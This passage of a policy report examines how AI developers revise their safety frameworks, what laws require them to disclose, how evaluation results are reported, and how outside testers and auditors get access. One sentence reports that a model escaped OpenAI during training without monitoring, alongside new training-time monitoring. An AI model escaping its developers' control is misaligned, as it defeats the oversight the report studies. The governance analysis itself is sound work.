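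Anthropic published redlines for both revisions, so neither was silent in Zhu's sense. One can still object that a company should not adjust a threshold as its models approach it. Mowshowitz expects developers to change their rules whenever a model crosses a line in a way that seems harmless, and would prefer that they keep to the line anyway, even if doing so has some downside. He also grants that a company that could never loosen a rule would have to avoid writing strict ones. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far.

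Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. A waiting period between publication and taking effect would make it harder to change a rule to suit a particular model. Alternatively, Anthropic could report its findings under both the old and new wording for the first few models after a change.

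### OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI is also rewriting its rules as its models approach or reach the thresholds in them. When it announced the rewrite in August, it had found only that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, before it had replaced the old framework, so it did not avoid the rating by changing the definition first. OpenAI says it is rewriting the framework because most of the text dates from December 2023 and no longer suits the systems it builds, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company told Axios that its new safety measures were part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the break-in.

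Some of the new measures are stricter. OpenAI now requires a monitoring system that checks all text a model produces during reinforcement learning, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes and uses about 20% more computing. OpenAI ran no such monitoring on the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what the model could do. If the new framework included a promise to monitor training, outsiders could hold the company to it.

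OpenAI's last revision is a reason for caution. When it replaced its first framework in April 2025, it materially changed 32 existing commitments and weakened 30 of them, by Zhu's count. It announced some of the weaker terms, including the clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival is careless, but not a footnote saying that models derived from a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

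OpenAI also dissolved the team responsible for the framework in July, though it plans to involve outside organisations in the revision. The case for setting thresholds in advance was that nobody yet knew which model would cross them or what the consequences of a delay would be. OpenAI now knows both for several models, so it will choose the new rules knowing their consequences. The company can't solve this problem alone, but the outside organisations could help.

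### Rules vague enough to stay the same

A company with vague rules has less need to revise them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development.

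If a company has promised only to "consider" a pause, it can decide not to pause without changing its published rules. Zhu's count of weakened commitments would not include that decision, and might make a company with specific rules look worse than one that promised little. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened without a clear justification, and argue that outsiders need change logs to tell a reasonable adaptation from a retreat.

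Their scores go out of date quickly for the same reason. The study appeared in December 2025, two months before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so the 34% applies to a version no longer in force. The scores also measure what companies promise, and companies may do more or less than that.

### What the law makes companies explain

Under California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to review their frameworks at least once a year. They must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a change log explaining how and why the framework changed.

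Zhu argues that neither set of rules requires enough detail. A company can justify a revision without listing the promises it changed, and a change log can group the changes by theme instead of listing each one. He found no sign that California's requirement had reduced companies' silence about changes. The strict rate was 60% in the three pairs completed before the requirement took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards, but eight pairs are too few to show what effect the law had.

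Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Companies would still have to decide which changes are material, and Zhu's own judgments on this sometimes differed from his coding models' outputs. But readers could check the list against a redline. The European AI Office already receives the updates it would need to calculate a silent revision rate for every company that has signed the code.

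The California law also allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that loosens a rule before releasing a model has presumably not violated it, and the law gives the company 30 days to explain the change.

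## Whether outsiders can check the results

Anyone can compare two published versions of a safety framework, but test results are harder to check because the model, tasks and transcripts usually stay inside the company. Suppose a system card reports that a model scored 55% on a private set of biology questions and concludes that the model could not help a novice make a weapon. A reader can't tell from this how hard the questions were, whether the model refused some of them, or what score would have changed the conclusion.

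### What a reader would need

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, written after consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, and the table groups those that matter most for checking a capability finding.

| What the company would disclose | What a reader could then judge |
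|---|---|
| The number of questions and at least one example | Whether the test resembles the feared harm, and how much chance could have affected the score |
| The exact version of the model | Whether the company tested the model it released or an earlier, possibly weaker one |
| The safeguards that were on | Whether a low score reflects refusals |
| Prompts, tools, attempts and limits on computing | Whether an attacker could get more out of the model |
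| Average and best scores, the number of runs and the uncertainty | Whether the model sometimes does much better than its average |
| The scores that would rule the ability in or out, and when the company chose them | Whether the conclusion follows from the result |
| The time staff had to interpret the results before release | Whether a bad result could have changed the plan |

A score from a small set of questions can be imprecise. If the private set has 33 questions and the model got 18 right, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 38% to 70%. A company that treats a success rate below 60% as ruling out the capability could not be confident that the model was below that threshold.

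McCaslin and colleagues also give an example of a rule for interpreting scores, in line with Righetti's point about easy tests. A company might register in advance that it will treat a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, as strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skill, and that it will test further if the score is higher.

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a company could satisfy it by fully describing a poor test. Its criteria call for summary statistics but not for transcripts, which outsiders would need to work out why a model failed. Outsiders also cannot confirm from a document that the company ran the test as described.

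### What system cards leave out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard, which they had helped to write, to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The standard has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives for different kinds of test, so the comparison counted 23. For eight of these, at least one report fully met the criterion on at least one test. For another eight, reports met the criterion only partly. No report met any of the remaining seven, even partly.

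None of the three companies gave an example question, fully described how it elicited the model's capabilities, or stated concretely which results would have overturned its conclusion. Even the best-documented tests had large gaps. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one o3 test, Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google DeepMind met at most 5 of 19.

A small omission in a report can mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which models picked a single correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, so this was not concealment. But a reader of OpenAI's report would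 have had little reason to suspect that o3 might outperform o1 under a different format.

Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the rest of the industry probably disclosed less. They also gave each company a chance to object to its assessment. But three reports from spring 2025 are a small and now dated sample, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison for 2026 system cards.

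Some later reports contain more detail, though this doesn't show that the others have improved. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes biology thresholds. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the output limit for each model call (65,536 tokens), says that the developer ran each automated biology benchmark three times, and explains how the developer distinguished refusals from wrong answers on several tests.

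*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined reporting more broadly, using about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, mostly from ordinary benchmarks. It found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because some results were collected automatically and settings given in the original documents may not have reached the database.

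For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Different settings could explain many of these gaps, but readers can't check this if the organisations don't report their settings.

### Who tests from outside, and on whose terms

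Even with better reporting, the public must rely on the company's word, so many proposals would have outsiders check the results. The arrangements vary, and the table describes what is typical.

| Form | Who grants access | Who pays | Who may publish | Can the finding stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | The developer, usually voluntarily | The public | The institute, within agreed terms | Only if the developer chooses to act on it |
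| Contracted evaluator | The developer | Often the developer, though some evaluators refuse payment | Depends on the contract | Only if the developer chooses to act on it |
| Embedded evaluator | The developer, for longer and with internal data | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Only if the agreement provides for it |
| Full audit, as proposed | The developer, on standard terms | Usually the developer, until someone finds a better model | The auditor, with sensitive parts removed | Not directly, but insurers, customers or regulators could respond |
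| Tester using the released product | No special permission needed | The tester or its funders | The tester | No, because the model is already out |

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. These are practical examples of the company control over testing that Grill criticizes.

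Evaluators can partly protect themselves with their own rules. SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, discloses which versions it received, and promises to say publicly if its access was inadequate. It accepts money to cover costs in some engagements, refuses it in others, and discloses which. These rules let a reader judge how much weight to give SecureBio's findings, but the developer still decides whether to grant the access SecureBio requests.

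A tester can avoid that dependence by waiting until the model is released. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 78 reports on individual models by December 2026. The firm writes its own benchmarks, runs new models on them and publishes every result. But these tests come too late to affect the initial release, and testers with only the public product have to test the model with its safeguards on.

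Publication rights matter even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a serious flaw and each evaluator independently has a 60% chance of finding it. A company that hires one evaluator and must publish the report will get a clean report 40% of the time. A company that hires three and publishes only the most favourable report can show a clean one 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). A reader who sees only the published report can't tell how many evaluators the company hired. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

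### When evaluators design a test but can't run it alone

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of control that the word "independent" can blur. Design authority is control over what to test and how. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing, data, funding and model access that the test needs. The paper defines evaluators as independent if they can reach and communicate their own judgements without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies these resources, and can repeat their tests and keep testing over time.

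The study examined 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In one exercise in 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran any models. Across the African projects, evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure had at most partial independence.

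Most of these projects did not test for dangerous capabilities, and Adan and colleagues relied on public documents, which may omit some of what participants did. Still, the distinction fits a specialist firm that writes its own hacking challenges and runs them on a developer's model. The firm chooses the tasks, but the developer can decide which version of the model the firm tests, for how long, and whether it can test the next one.

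### Embedded evaluators and full audits

An embedded evaluator works with a company's staff and internal data over a longer period. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites Anthropic's September 2026 announcement of such an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. METR did something similar when it examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated research speed, which it could not have done by testing a released model.

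Evaluators who are given access may still be restricted in what they can tell others. In October 2026 Reuters reported a fight over how much of these independent reviews companies would make public. Evaluators who work with a company for a long time could also adopt its assumptions, although they would be better placed to notice when the company does not follow its written safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues go further and propose full audits, in which outsiders would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole organisation, including internal use of models, protection against theft and how managers make safety decisions. An audit this broad might have found that Anthropic had left classifiers off for some contractors' conversations.

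The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all developers of advanced models. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, where auditors see more private information and rely less on company statements. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

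Audits would also need updating, since a company can change a model or its safeguards within days. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Yang and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside testers from 2023 to early 2025, and none specified when its findings would expire. Only seven described the evaluators' access or resources, and only three gave any details of how the company selected people for the evaluation, their conflicts of interest or their contracts.

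To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, a body that audits the auditors, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they assess. Several authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits, which is a reason to examine the proposal carefully but not to dismiss the argument for outside verification.

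### How people read the results

Disclosing more helps only if someone can use the information. Staufer and colleagues interviewed 10 experts from companies, non-profits and government bodies. Two of them said that policymakers, who have little time and limited technical knowledge, often read evaluation reports only for the main points. The paper concludes that other evaluators currently use the reports more than policymakers do. Three interviewees said that people judge evaluators informally, by reputation and impressions of their work, much as the physicists Collins studied judged one another.

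Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 12 people at nine organisations between February and April 2026 (the abstract gives 10). Nearly all the technical evaluators wanted enough detail to repeat a test. All the policy participants wanted to know who had reported a score, and said policymakers needed clear takeaways because they had little time to piece together technical details. The team therefore built two displays of the same data. If nobody has recorded the prompt settings, researchers see a list of the missing fields, while other readers see a sentence stating that the prompting is not documented.

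The samples are small, and neither study included observations of an official using a result to make a decision. The claim that policymakers mostly skim evaluation reports is plausible but based on only two people. If it is right, publishing more settings will mainly help specialists, and officials will depend on them to point out doubtful conclusions. A short warning beside the headline finding may then help officials more than additional detail about methods.

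### What companies have to allow

Few rules require companies to let outsiders check their results. Staufer and colleagues reviewed 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies, and found only two that required or recommended that reports describe evaluators' access and resources. One was the European Union's AI Act, read together with a draft of its code of practice.

Companies that sign the final code promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for the most serious risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator. They also send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on the model, so the regulator gets evidence that may never be made public.

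California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but a developer can comply by reporting that none were.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). A company that restricted its auditor's access would be breaking a voluntary commitment, not a law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives that July, has "Independent Evaluation, and Reporting" in its full title.

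### The case for keeping some details secret

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. A question about enhancing a particular virus could help an attacker, as could the prompts that got the model to answer it. Public questions can end up in training data, so Gray Swan keeps its questions private, but outsiders then can't judge whether they are good. Elicitation methods can be commercially valuable. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, and argue that publication alone is therefore not enough to justify trust.

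Redaction solves part of the problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (March 2025) recommends publishing one example question from each benchmark, with hazardous details such as the name of the virus removed. A single question also gives developers very little to train on. The recommendation came before three of the Forum's founding companies released the reports that Reed and colleagues examined.

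McCaslin and colleagues propose attestation for details that would be dangerous even in redacted form. Under this arrangement, the company shows the material to an independent body, such as a government institute, which publishes a statement about what it saw. METR did something similar when it reviewed redacted passages of Anthropic's risk report. Readers must then trust the reviewer instead of the company, which is an improvement if the reviewer chose its own questions and can publish its disagreements.

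Brundage and colleagues suggest further protections for audits. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI systems could summarise material too sensitive to share, though auditors would need a way to check the summaries. The board, executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full report, and the public would get a redacted one.

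Much of the information readers lack would be of little use to an attacker and doesn't need these protections. This includes how many questions a test had, which version of the model took it, how many attempts it got and how long staff had to read the results. Companies have a better reason for hesitating to publish the score that would have changed their minds, since they weigh several kinds of evidence and don't want to commit to one number. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a much higher risk, while remaining free to revise it. Readers could then see whether a company changed its interpretation after the scores came in.
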